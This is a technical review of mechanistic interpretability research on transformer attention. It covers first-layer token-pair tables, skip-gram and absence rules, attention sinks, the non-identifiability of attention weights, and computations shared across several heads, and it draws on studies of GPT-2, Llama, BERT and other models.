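
ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The task only calls for a weight from each feature to itself (the useful weights), but the matrix $W^\top W$ also contains a weight from every feature to every other (the interference weights). In two models trained from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

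In this simple case, the interference weights could be identified by their small size. In a more elaborate version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold separated them. Neither toy model contains attention, and Olah and colleagues describe the note as preliminary.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer with four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. The paper rewrote the model as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, of which about 105 million are entries in the four heads' attention-score tables.

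They then estimated how much a connection changes the model's predictions, and whether removing it makes them better or worse. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this connection has makes the predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model counteract it. For connections from "IN", size was a poor guide to usefulness, but for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections were also very useful.

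The "IN" example concerns a direct path from token to output, not an attention score. Turner and colleagues report that entries in the attention-score tables usually affect the output less, but that size, effect and usefulness are related in much the same way. A large entry in a first-layer table is therefore a reason to look for a purpose, though it may not have one.

### Skip-gram rules from the table

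The skip-gram rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 small predict features of a head's output, so they combine where the head attends with what it moves. To find these features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each head. This small network rewrites the head's output as a sum of a few of 2,048 features. For the input to each layer, they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features. In the first layer, each of these input features can be matched with the tokens or positions that activate it most.

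For a given output feature of a head, each input feature has a value score, which measures how much it raises the output feature if the head attends to it. Each pair of input features has an attention score, which measures how strongly a current token with one feature attends to an earlier token with the other. If the pair's attention score and the value score of the earlier token's feature are both positive, the pair becomes a skip-gram rule for the output feature.

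There are about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 partners with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs twice, once by the product of the two scores and once using gradients, which measure how much a small change in a pair's attention score would change the output feature on a sample of text. The pairs at the top of the list form the description of the output feature, which predicts that the feature is active if any of them matches.

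Some lists are very short. One feature of head 0 in the first layer is active at the word "then" in sentences such as "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then …". Its top pair has "If" as the earlier token, with a value score of 0.139, and "then" as the current token, with an attention score of 0.132. This pair explains most of what the feature does. Another feature of the same head responds to text about cars and has a longer list, with "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" as earlier tokens and "sober", "cruise" and "accelerate" among the current tokens.

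Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 random features per head. For each feature, they took texts in which it was most active and an equal number in which it was inactive, then chose the rules on one half and tested them on the other. They measured precision, the share of a rule list's positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of active cases that the list finds. The resulting curves show a relatively good fit that improves as the list grows. The gradient ranking found more of the active cases with short lists, but at lower precision. The figure of around 100 rules per feature, mentioned earlier, comes from this test.

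The test was fairly lenient. It used only the strongest examples of each feature, and the inactive texts were random, so they were seldom similar enough to the active ones to expose an overly general rule. Friedman and colleagues also set precision to 1 whenever a list made no positive predictions. The result shows that lists of token pairs capture the clear cases, but the weaker activations of a feature remain mostly untested.

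### Absence and counting

Skip-gram rules treat each token pair separately, although the tokens in an attention row compete for a fixed amount of attention. A token can therefore weaken a feature by drawing attention away from another token. Friedman and colleagues call such a token a distractor and the resulting pattern an absence rule, because the feature is fully active only when the distractor is absent.

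One first-layer feature responds to "com" at the end of a web address. Its skip-gram rule is "://" followed by "com", but "com" has a higher attention score with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079). When "twitter" is in the text, it suppresses the feature, probably mainly by drawing attention away from "://", since its own value score is only −0.007.

The paper gives two figures for how common this is in the first layer. The abstract says that over a fourth of features have absence rules, and the introduction says that over a third of skip-gram features have at least one distractor. These may be fractions of different totals, since "skip-gram features" could exclude features that no skip-gram rule describes. The main text and the appendix also use different definitions. Both require a token with a negative value score and a higher attention score than a reference token, but the main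 text chooses the reference token by its value score alone, whereas the appendix chooses the pair with the highest product of value score and attention score. Friedman and colleagues don't state which definition produced which figure, so the share can't be given more precisely than between a quarter and somewhat over a third. It grows in later layers.

Distractors matter less often than these shares suggest, because only 5% to 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram pattern also contain the distractor. To test whether distractors cause the drop, Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated a first-layer feature and inserted one to four copies of the distractor at the beginning. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy.

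Competition also lets a head respond to how often a token occurs. Suppose the exponentiated score of some token is $a$, and those of all the other tokens add up to $Z$. If the token occurs $n$ times, its copies together receive

$$\frac{n a}{n a + Z}$$

of the attention. If one copy gets 20%, two copies get 33% and four get 50% (ignoring position and holding $Z$ fixed). Friedman and colleagues found such a counting rule in head 10 of the first layer, where a feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. They give only isolated examples of counting rules and no estimate of how common they are.

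Because tokens compete for a head's attention, even a complete list of skip-gram rules can fail to describe what a layer computes. Suppose every text consists of A or B, then C or D, then a question mark, and the right answer is "yes" after A C and B D but "no" after A D and B C. Each earlier token alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so no sum of separate rules can give the right answer every time, but two attention heads can. The first head attends to B if B is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes "yes" for C and "no" for D. The second head attends to A if A is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it writes "no" for C and "yes" for D. In a list of rules, the first head's high score for B would look pointless because attending to B writes nothing, but without that score the head would write the wrong answer half the time.

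### Long lists and noise

A first-layer head can follow its table exactly and still seem to have no rule. In one row "tarian" attends to "Liber", in another "chloride" attends to "sodium", and in a third the query attends to a token that only happens to overlap with it. A text of 256 tokens contains about 33,000 pairs of positions, so a thousand such texts cover at most 1.3% of one head's token–token table, and rare pairs may appear only once. Someone inspecting these patterns for a rule therefore has little chance of guessing the rest of the table.

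A short program can't hold the table either, which may partly explain why GPT-2's early layers suited Friedman and colleagues' rule lists better than Hayes and colleagues' programs.

We can distinguish a long list of token pairs from noise by testing it on new text. If scores were redrawn for every text, as in the random baseline for sparse rows, we couldn't use a high score for "Liber" and "tarian" in one text to predict their score in the next. In the first layer, the token–token term stays the same apart from the small effect of position on $\sigma$, so we can look it up, add the other terms and predict the row. This also works for interference, because accidental overlaps are as permanent as useful ones.

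Telling useful entries from accidental ones requires evidence from outside the table. Useful entries should reflect the training text, as the AUROC of 0.88 for head 7 suggests. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It keeps only the leading terms of the training gradients and finds that attention comes to favour earlier tokens that help predict what follows the current one. Useful entries should also reappear after retraining from a different initialization, as the useful weights did in the toy model of Olah and colleagues. Removing useful entries should make the model's predictions worse.

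Turner and colleagues used this last criterion to estimate how long a list of useful connections would have to be. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output barely changed their model's performance. They estimated from a random sample that about 2.4% of all connections account for 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million entries, nearly three times the model's number of parameters.

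## Large attention weights that change little

A head's output depends on its values as well as its attention weights, so a token can get most of the weight in a row and still have almost no effect on the output. Before looking for the rule behind a sparse pattern, it's worth checking that its large weights affect the output.

### Weight times value

The simplest case is a heavily attended token with a small value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, moved the output matrix inside a head's weighted sum, so that each token contributes a single vector (with $b_V$ the value bias):

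$$f(x_j) = W_O\,(W_V x_j + b_V)$$

One proposal is to measure a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, $A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of by its weight alone. A token with 90% of the weight and an unweighted vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with 10% of the weight and an unweighted vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than twice as much.

They tried this on BERT, whose input has a separator marker after each passage. Earlier work had found that separators get very large attention weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. This is because a separator's vector tends to be shorter where its weight is larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the weight and the length largely cancel. The correlation is −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for other tokens.

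Among ordinary words, rare ones tend to have longer vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), although average attention weight hardly depends on word frequency. In a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each German word with its English counterpart more accurately by using weighted vector lengths than by using attention weights alone.

A short weighted vector is good evidence that an entry does little, but a long one is weaker evidence that it does much. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that no later layer uses. The measure also doesn't detect when contributions are the same for every token. The head that distinguished French from Finnish gave every token the same value, of length 1, so its weighted lengths equaled its weights, but moving the weight to other tokens changed nothing.

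### When a head has nothing to fetch

The weights in each row of an attention pattern sum to one, even if the text contains nothing relevant to the head. If all the scores are equal, the head still writes the average of the value vectors. To write almost nothing, it has to put most of its weight on a token with a short value vector. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and it is usually the first one in the text.

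Suppose a sink has weight $w$ and a value of zero. Let $\bar h_i$ be the output the head would have if it divided all its attention among the other tokens in the same proportions. Then

$$h_i = (1 - w)\,\bar h_i$$

A sink weight of 0.9 reduces the head's output to a tenth, and a weight of 0.99 reduces it to a hundredth. The sink therefore controls the size of the head's output, even though its own contribution is negligible. If we removed the token and let the softmax redistribute its weight, a head with $w = 0.99$ would write a hundred times as much as before, so showing that an entry moves no information doesn't show that it can be deleted.

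In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. On 64-token texts, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL had sinks. With random tokens in place of real text, the shares were still 91% and 70%. Sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters.

In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's residual stream has a far larger norm than those of other tokens, but its keys and values have much smaller norms. The token still receives large attention weights because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which more than offsets the key's small norm.

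Gu and colleagues also trained models with a sigmoid instead of the softmax, so that weights don't have to sum to one. No sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters, which is good evidence that the sum constraint is at least part of the cause. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, based on tasks in which a model has to react only to a trigger.

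*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disagrees with this emphasis on the softmax. It traces sinks to one layer, where the first token's representation suddenly becomes very large and nearly identical for all inputs. Sinks consistently appear in the layers after that. This explains how later heads find the token, but not why training would produce such a token. The sigmoid experiment bears on the second question, so both accounts could be right.

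If sinks let a model turn heads off, a model with another way to do this shouldn't need them. Gated Attention multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that depends on the input, so the head can write nothing regardless of its attention weights. Its developers claim better performance without a sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead presents two methods that help the sink form sooner. One drops the prediction made at the start-of-text token from the training objective, and the other reserves part of the residual stream for the first position. Both outperformed an ordinary transformer and did about as well as Gated Attention. I think models benefit from having a clean way to turn heads down, and which one they have matters less.

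### Whether the first layers have a sink

Peng and colleagues also worked out how a model can recognise the first position when nothing marks it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens average several vectors that point in partly different directions, and such an average is shorter. If all values have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$ with some common direction, then for a row with weights $p_j$

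$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_j p_j v_j \Big\rVert^2 = c^2 + (1 - c^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

The last sum is 1 for the first token, so its output has length 1. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens and $c = 0.5$, its output has length of about 0.51. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th.

The model's feed-forward layers, which follow each attention layer and process every position separately, amplify this difference. After two rounds of attention and feed-forward processing, the first position has a very long vector that points in the same direction for every text. Heads from layer 2 onwards can then attend to it.

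Several measurements fit this timing. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds little attention to the first token in the initial layers and a sudden jump around layer 2, where the token's vector also becomes very long. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested the earlier finding about the first two layers during training. In three models with about 1 billion active parameters, neither layer had a first-token head at any sampled checkpoint. Sinks also didn't spread upwards from layer 2. In OLMo 1B, the first one appeared in layer 4 after 10 billion training tokens, and layer 2 had none until 264 billion.

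Xu concludes that the absence of sinks in the first two layers is a property of the architecture, but figures from Peng and colleagues are evidence against this. The figures give the share of heads with a sink, averaged over all layers from a given one upwards, and subtracting these averages gives the share for each layer.

| Model | Layer 0, with start token | Layer 1, with start token | Layers 0 and 1, without it |
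|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 100% | 0% |

The start token is the same in every text, so a first-layer head can give it a high score from the table of token pairs alone. Without a start token, the first position contains an ordinary word, and nothing in Llama's first-layer scores identifies it as the first. Xu tested on synthetic sequences of filler and random tokens, apparently without a start token. The fair comparison is therefore with the last column, where the two studies agree.

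Attention sinks form differently in different models. In Mistral-7B, they depend almost entirely on the start token, and removing it cuts the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%. In GPT-2, position vectors make the first position recognisable at the input. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to the query bias, the first feed-forward layer's effect on the position vector, and the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakens, removes or relocates the sink. The paper concludes that sinks have no universal mechanism.

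A sink on the first token follows a simple rule, so it can't explain a sparse pattern that has no clear rule, but sinks on other tokens might. Gu and colleagues cite earlier findings of sinks on words that have little meaning and no fixed position. A head that puts its spare attention weight on such words would look sparse and unpredictable but move very little information. This could be detected from the lengths of the value vectors.

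### Different rows, same output

Different rows can give the same output even when the tokens' values differ. Take three tokens with values 1, 2 and 3. The rows (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) all give an output of 2, as does every row of the form $(a,\, 1-2a,\, a)$ with $a$ between 0 and ½. The effective numbers of tokens for the first three rows are 2, 1 and 3, so the output doesn't determine how sparse a row is.

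Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that long texts always leave this kind of freedom. Collect the transformed values $f(x_j)$ as the rows of a matrix $T$. Adding a change $\delta$ to a row of attention weights leaves the output unchanged if

$$\delta\, T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

For a text of 1,024 tokens, $\delta$ has 1,024 components. The values come from a head with 64 dimensions, so $T$ has rank at most 64, and the first condition gives at most 64 independent equations. The row can therefore change in at least 960 independent directions, or at least 959 if the weights must still sum to one. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these 959 directions gives another valid row with the same output.

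Sparse rows are a special case for how far attention weights can change without changing the output. Brunner and colleagues note that the argument can fail when one token has all the weight. Such a row can change only by moving weight from that token to others, which preserves the output only if the token's value is a weighted average of the other tokens' values. This is common when the values are single numbers. For example, 2 is a weighted average of 1 and 3.

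In 64 dimensions, it can very rarely be possible to move much of a large weight to other tokens without changing the output. Suppose the 1,024 values are random vectors whose components have variance 1. Each has a length of about 8, but the other 1,023 reach only about 3.2 along its direction. No average of those others reaches 8, so a row with all its weight on one token typically has no alternative, despite the 959 directions. By the same calculation, if a token has a weight of 0.9 and the rest is spread thinly, no alternative row can lower that weight below about 0.83.

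Trained values vary less than random ones, so attention weights can change more with little effect on the output. This is especially clear in the first layer of models that rotate queries and keys, where a value depends only on the token. If "the" occurs five times in a text, all five copies have the same value, and weight can move between them without changing the output. First-layer patterns could look erratic partly because they favour one copy in one row and another copy in the next, which makes no difference to the head's output.

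### Which alternatives count

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that many of these alternative patterns are impossible for any head to compute. With 64-dimensional keys, the score matrix for a text has rank at most 64, like the token–token tables. Changing every row independently generally raises the rank above this limit.

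Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review they constructed 1,000 alternative patterns that left the head's output unchanged, and every pattern needed a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce. However, they built the alternatives from random combinations, which are unlikely to have low rank, while more carefully chosen alternatives might have it. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested but can still be non-unique.

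The alternative rows also give the same output on only one text. If the third token's value changes from 3 to 6, the row (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives 3.5, the row (0, 1, 0) still gives 2 and the even row gives 3. So which pattern a model computes matters for predicting its output on other texts, even when the output on a single text doesn't depend on it.

Another response is to subtract from each row of attention weights its component in the directions that don't affect the output. Brunner and colleagues call what remains effective attention. In the example with three tokens, all three rows have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These weights no longer sum to one, and in other cases some can be negative. In BERT, the large peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappears under this measure, which agrees with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found.

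Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, adjusted the subtraction so that rows still sum to one, which turns all three example rows into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Their version can contain negative weights, although they claim to prove that it never does. With the same values, the row (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes roughly (0.76, 0.33, −0.09). Both versions depend only on the values and the head's output, so they can't recover how the head chose its weights, though they may show more clearly which tokens an output is consistent with.

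### Attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) began a wider dispute about attention with *Attention is not Explanation*, where they found that very different attention weights could give the same predictions. The same year, Serrano and Smith reported that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, but removing lightly attended ones sometimes caused catastrophic failures. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

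*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the reply as separating two properties of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model uses. Attention weights can be plausible without being faithful, and only an intervention on the model can show whether they are faithful. On this view, the existence of alternative weights shows that an attention pattern isn't the only possible explanation, but not that it explains nothing.

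Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Naim and Asher point out that a film review may contain several favourable passages, any one of which is enough to classify it. Shifting attention from one passage to another leaves the prediction unchanged, even though the model was using the first. They also note that the early studies didn't use full transformers.

Naim and Asher reran the comparison using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to generate alternative patterns. Once Naim and Asher applied their projection, the original and alternative patterns were the same up to numerical precision. This result is weaker than it seems, because two rows with the same head output must have the same projection by construction. Swapping in a different projected pattern shifted the predictions, which shows that the models depended on the information their attention moved.

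I think Jain and Wallace's warning matters more than the reply to it when a sparse pattern has no clear rule. Their opponents could at least point to weights that looked sensible. That isn't possible with an unstructured pattern, so all the evidence that it matters has to come from interventions.

### Small weights that matter

The opposite mistake is to ignore entries because they are small. *Layer-Matched Sparse Attention for Low-Redundancy 3D Reconstruction* (Mahdi, Salim and colleagues, 2026) studies VGGT, a transformer that works out camera positions and 3D shapes from a set of photos. VGGT divides each photo into patches, which serve as tokens, and in 24 of its layers patches can attend to patches from all the photos.

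In layers 10 to 16, Mahdi and colleagues stopped each patch from attending to the patches that show the same point in other photos. In one scene, this removed 30 of 33,312 tokens per query. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of other tokens, chosen in three different ways. The losses below are in points on a 0-to-100 pose score, which measures how often the model gets the relative position of two cameras right to within a few degrees.

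| Tokens removed | Share of attention | Room | Courtyard | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching patches | 3–4% | 22.1 | 49.2 | 17.7 |
| Heaviest other tokens | 7–11% | 6.5 | 23.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest lift | 1–14% | 29.7 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| Random | not given | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The intact model scored 58.3 on the courtyard, so removing 3% to 4% of the attention eliminated most of its accuracy. A token's lift is the attention it gets from one query divided by the average attention it gets from all queries. A sink gets a lot of attention but has a lift close to 1, because nearly every query attends to it. Removing the tokens with the highest lift did the most damage in all three scenes, although only 13% of them were in the areas that showed the same point.

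Mahdi and colleagues had used these scenes to develop their method, and the result concerns the middle layers of a vision model. We can't infer from it how often small weights matter in the first layers of a language model. But it rules out the general assumption that we can discard a pattern's small entries and keep the computation.

In VGGT's early layers, by contrast, attention was broad. When Mahdi and colleagues restricted layers 0 to 8 to patches from the same photo, the courtyard score fell by 33.1 points. They then gave these layers a set of special tokens from every photo and a sample of 256 patches from the other photos, reweighted to represent the rest. Every query in a layer used the same sample, and the drop shrank to 0.9 points. These layers needed information from the other photos, but each patch didn't need its own selection of tokens.

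## Attention computations spread over several heads

Researchers usually look for a rule one head at a time, which assumes that each head performs one task alone. Many heads perform several unrelated tasks, so no single rule fits their patterns. Several heads can also share a task, in which case no one head's pattern shows the whole task.

One head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero) copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of picture links. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) wrote test texts for each task and removed that layer's heads one at a time. Removing this head affected the model's loss the most on both tasks.

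They also inspected all 144 heads in the model, looking for a common theme among the ten output features each head contributed to most. Only 14 heads had one, so about 90% of the heads seem to have at least two tasks. The count depends on how broadly we define a task. For example, the ten features for one head in layer 5 all track the topic of the text. The annotator recorded several tasks because the topics are unrelated, but tracking the topic could also fairly count as a single task.

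### Two heads and three rules

In this example, the text is "Tom ran. Then Ann saw Tom", with the full stop as a separate token, and there are three rules: attend to the previous token, attend to the last full stop, and attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Head 1 gives a score of 4 to any token picked out by the previous-token rule or the copy rule. Head 2 does the same for the full-stop rule and the copy rule. All other scores are 0, so a token with a score of 4 gets about 55 times as much weight as a token with a score of 0.

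| Current token | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Then" | full stop 0.95 | full stop 0.95 |
| "saw" | "Ann" 0.92 | full stop 0.92 |
| second "Tom" | "saw" 0.48, first "Tom" 0.48 | full stop 0.48, first "Tom" 0.48 |

The previous-token rule accounts for nearly all of head 1's weight at "saw" but only half at the second "Tom". The other half looks arbitrary without the copy rule. If the head had thirty rules and only one or two applied in any row, every row would still be sparse, but each rule alone would explain little of the pattern.

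Attention weights sum to one, so the copy rule cuts the previous token's weight at the second "Tom" by about half.

The copy rule is spread over both heads. Many researchers call any such sharing attention superposition, by analogy with models that store more features than they have dimensions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use the term only when a layer spreads computations over fewer heads than there are computations. Our two heads meet this stricter definition because they implement three rules. If they implemented only the copy rule, it would be distributed but not in superposition under that definition.

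Two heads can be enough to distinguish three rules because each rule uses a different combination of heads. Weight in head 1 alone indicates the previous token, weight in head 2 alone indicates the full stop, and weight in both indicates a copy. This sometimes fails, as at "Then", where the previous token is the full stop, so both heads attend to it as they would to a copy. An earlier constructed example used two heads for five such computations.

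### Features that several heads write

Kissane and colleagues looked for shared tasks in what a layer's heads write. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the output matrix, into one long vector and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct it from a few features. With $z_h$ for the output of head $h$ at this stage, a feature's activation is

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h w_h \cdot z_h + b\Big)$$

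The sum has one term for each head, so we can calculate how much each head contributes to the feature.

A small two-layer model has a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. Three heads in layer 1, the model's last layer, each explain more than 10% of the variation in this feature. Across all heads combined, earlier "Which" tokens explain more than half of the variation, and over 95% when the feature is strongly active. This task can be described briefly even though no head performs it alone. An autoencoder trained on a single head, like those Friedman and colleagues used to extract rules, could represent only that head's share.

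Other features come mostly from one head. In the same layer, one feature predicts "board" when "board" followed the current token earlier in the text, and a single induction head accounts for 94% of that feature's variation.

In the first four layers of GPT-2 small, most features respond to single tokens or pairs of tokens. The top six features of head 1 in the first layer are all variants of a feature for "of". Nine of the ten features for head 5 concern repeated tokens, which fits that head's tendency to attend to earlier copies of the current token. Head 9 tracks longer contexts such as headlines and sequential lists.

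By the usual measures, the first layer's autoencoder was the best of the twelve. It used three active features on average and recovered 99% of the loss, and Kissane and colleagues could interpret 29 of 30 randomly chosen features. But when they replaced the layer's real output with the autoencoder's reconstruction on a task that requires choosing between two names, performance dropped noticeably. The 99% is measured relative to deleting the layer's attention output, so if deletion increases the loss a lot, the missing 1% can still matter, especially on one specific task.

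Heads that seem to share a task may have different ones. Layer 5 has two induction heads that look redundant. In random repeated text where only one token matches the earlier passage, head 5 puts about 0.7 of its attention on the token that followed the match's earlier occurrence, while head 1 puts less than 0.3 there. When two or more tokens match, head 1 also puts more than 0.7 of its attention there. Kissane and colleagues noticed the difference in the autoencoder's features and then confirmed it without using the autoencoder.

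As Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, these features don't explain why the heads attended where they did.

### Combining patterns and rebuilding heads

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described a method for learning what moves and which heads move it at the same time. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Their "multitoken transcoder" finds features at the earlier tokens, moves them with attention, and decodes them at the current token. Each feature $f$ has its own attention pattern, a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's heads:

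$$A^{(f)} = \sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\, A^{h}$$

The weights $\lambda$ can be negative. In our example, subtracting head 2's pattern from head 1's cancels the attention to the first "Tom" and leaves positive weight on "saw". Training penalises both the error in the layer's output and the total activation of the features, so the method favours explanations that use few features at a time.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version in which every feature had to use a single head. For the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

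That last observation directly supports the idea that some patterns look unstructured because we examine heads separately. But it comes from inspecting examples, and Jermyn and colleagues give no count or separate result for the first layers.

A single layer may also be too small a unit of analysis. One autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. These layers were chosen because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers may share less.

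*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with one that has many more heads. In Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer, the replacement has about 6,000. Each new head reads and writes a single direction, and only the 64 with the largest activations contribute at any token. Training minimises the squared difference between the replacement's output and the original layer's. Groups of 64 new heads share their query and key weights, so each layer has 96 separate attention patterns.

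He and colleagues report that about a quarter of the new heads correspond to several of the original ones. One new head, which predicts "you" in repeated phrases, is split almost evenly between two induction heads in layer 5. They also had a language model describe samples of the new heads and scored how well the descriptions predicted the heads' activity. The scores fell with depth, so this test gives no sign that early attention is especially hard to describe. He and colleagues suggest that later heads may have more mixed purposes or that the scoring may handle long-range patterns poorly.

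Using a single direction to represent how a head chooses where to attend proved harder. He et al. wanted to give the new heads one-dimensional queries and keys too, but performance fell markedly when they made these smaller than in the original heads. Jermyn et al. tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of query and key features, with one direction on each side. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. They suspect that a reasonable number of such pairs can't reproduce the patterns, though they haven't ruled out a fault in the training. They saw explaining why models attend where they do as the main remaining problem.

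### Splitting the weights

Adversarial parameter decomposition, the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, r_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $r_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. An attention layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all the layer's heads, so a single piece can affect every head.

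A matrix can be split up like this in endless ways. To choose one, Bushnaq and colleagues look for pieces of which few are needed on any given text. A second network assigns each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. They then multiply the piece by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 always stays whole. A piece with importance 0 can be present, partly present or absent, and the model's output should stay about the same in every case.

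The training loss has five terms. Two measure how much the output changes, one for random values of $r$ and the other for values chosen to change it as much as possible. A third penalises importance, so that few pieces count as needed. A fourth penalises pieces that are needed often, which makes the method less likely to merge unrelated computations into one piece. The fifth keeps the remainder small.

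The damaging choices of $r$ are meant to rule out lookup tables. Without these tests, the method could invent one piece for each training text, mark only that piece as important, and reproduce every output without describing the model. The tests can switch the other texts' pieces back on, which would ruin the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is good evidence that the number in use depends on the model and not just on the number available.

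They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. The method uses about 10,000 pieces in total and 205 at an average token. With only the important pieces switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The network that assigns importance is far larger than the model, with listed dimensions that imply about 400 million parameters in its transformer layers alone.

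### Three tasks in one layer

Bushnaq and colleagues studied layer 1, the second attention layer, most closely. Its attention weights contain 15 query pieces, 48 key pieces, 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. If query piece $c$ reads direction $r_c$ and key piece $c'$ reads direction $t_{c'}$, the score in head $h$ (before the division by $\sqrt{d}$) is

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (r_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot R_{i-j}\, w^h_{c'}\big)\,(t_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

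The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates the query piece, and the last measures how strongly the earlier token activates the key piece. Only the middle factor differs between the six heads. It combines what the two pieces write into the head ($u^h_c$ and $w^h_{c'}$) with a rotation $R$ that depends on the distance between the tokens. Leaving aside the remainder and the unused pieces, the score is therefore a sum over 720 pairs, and we can calculate each pair's contribution separately.

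| Query piece | Key piece | Where it directs attention | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316, active at nearly every token | 329, active at nearly every token | to the last few tokens | 1, and more weakly most others |
| 316 | 119, punctuation, line breaks and some joining words | to earlier boundaries in the text | nearly all, at different distances |
| 308, "is", "seems" and similar verbs | 218, "it" | from the verb to "it" | 3, and a little in 5 |
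| 308 | 485, "there", "here" and "it" | from the verb to "there" or "here" | 3 and 5 |

Head 1 would normally count as the layer's previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. The second pair accounts for some of the rest, and also produces long-range attention to punctuation in head 4 and short-range attention in heads 0 and 5. These patterns are overlays of simple rules, like those in our invented example.

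Bushnaq and colleagues tested the first pair by removing query piece 316. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had favoured them, while removing any other query piece didn't clearly change the average pattern. Piece 316 also belongs to the second pair, so this test doesn't isolate the first. But on individual prompts, subtracting only the first pair's contribution from the scores also eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens.

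The value weights of the heads that share this task read mostly different parts of the residual stream, so the heads don't seem to be copies of one another and together may move more information than one head could. The evidence for this is weak, since the measured overlaps are close to what random matrices would give.

The pair that links "is" to "it" often applies where the link has no obvious use. For example, a verb late in the text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. In a single row, this would look like attention to an arbitrary word, but it follows the same rule as the useful cases.

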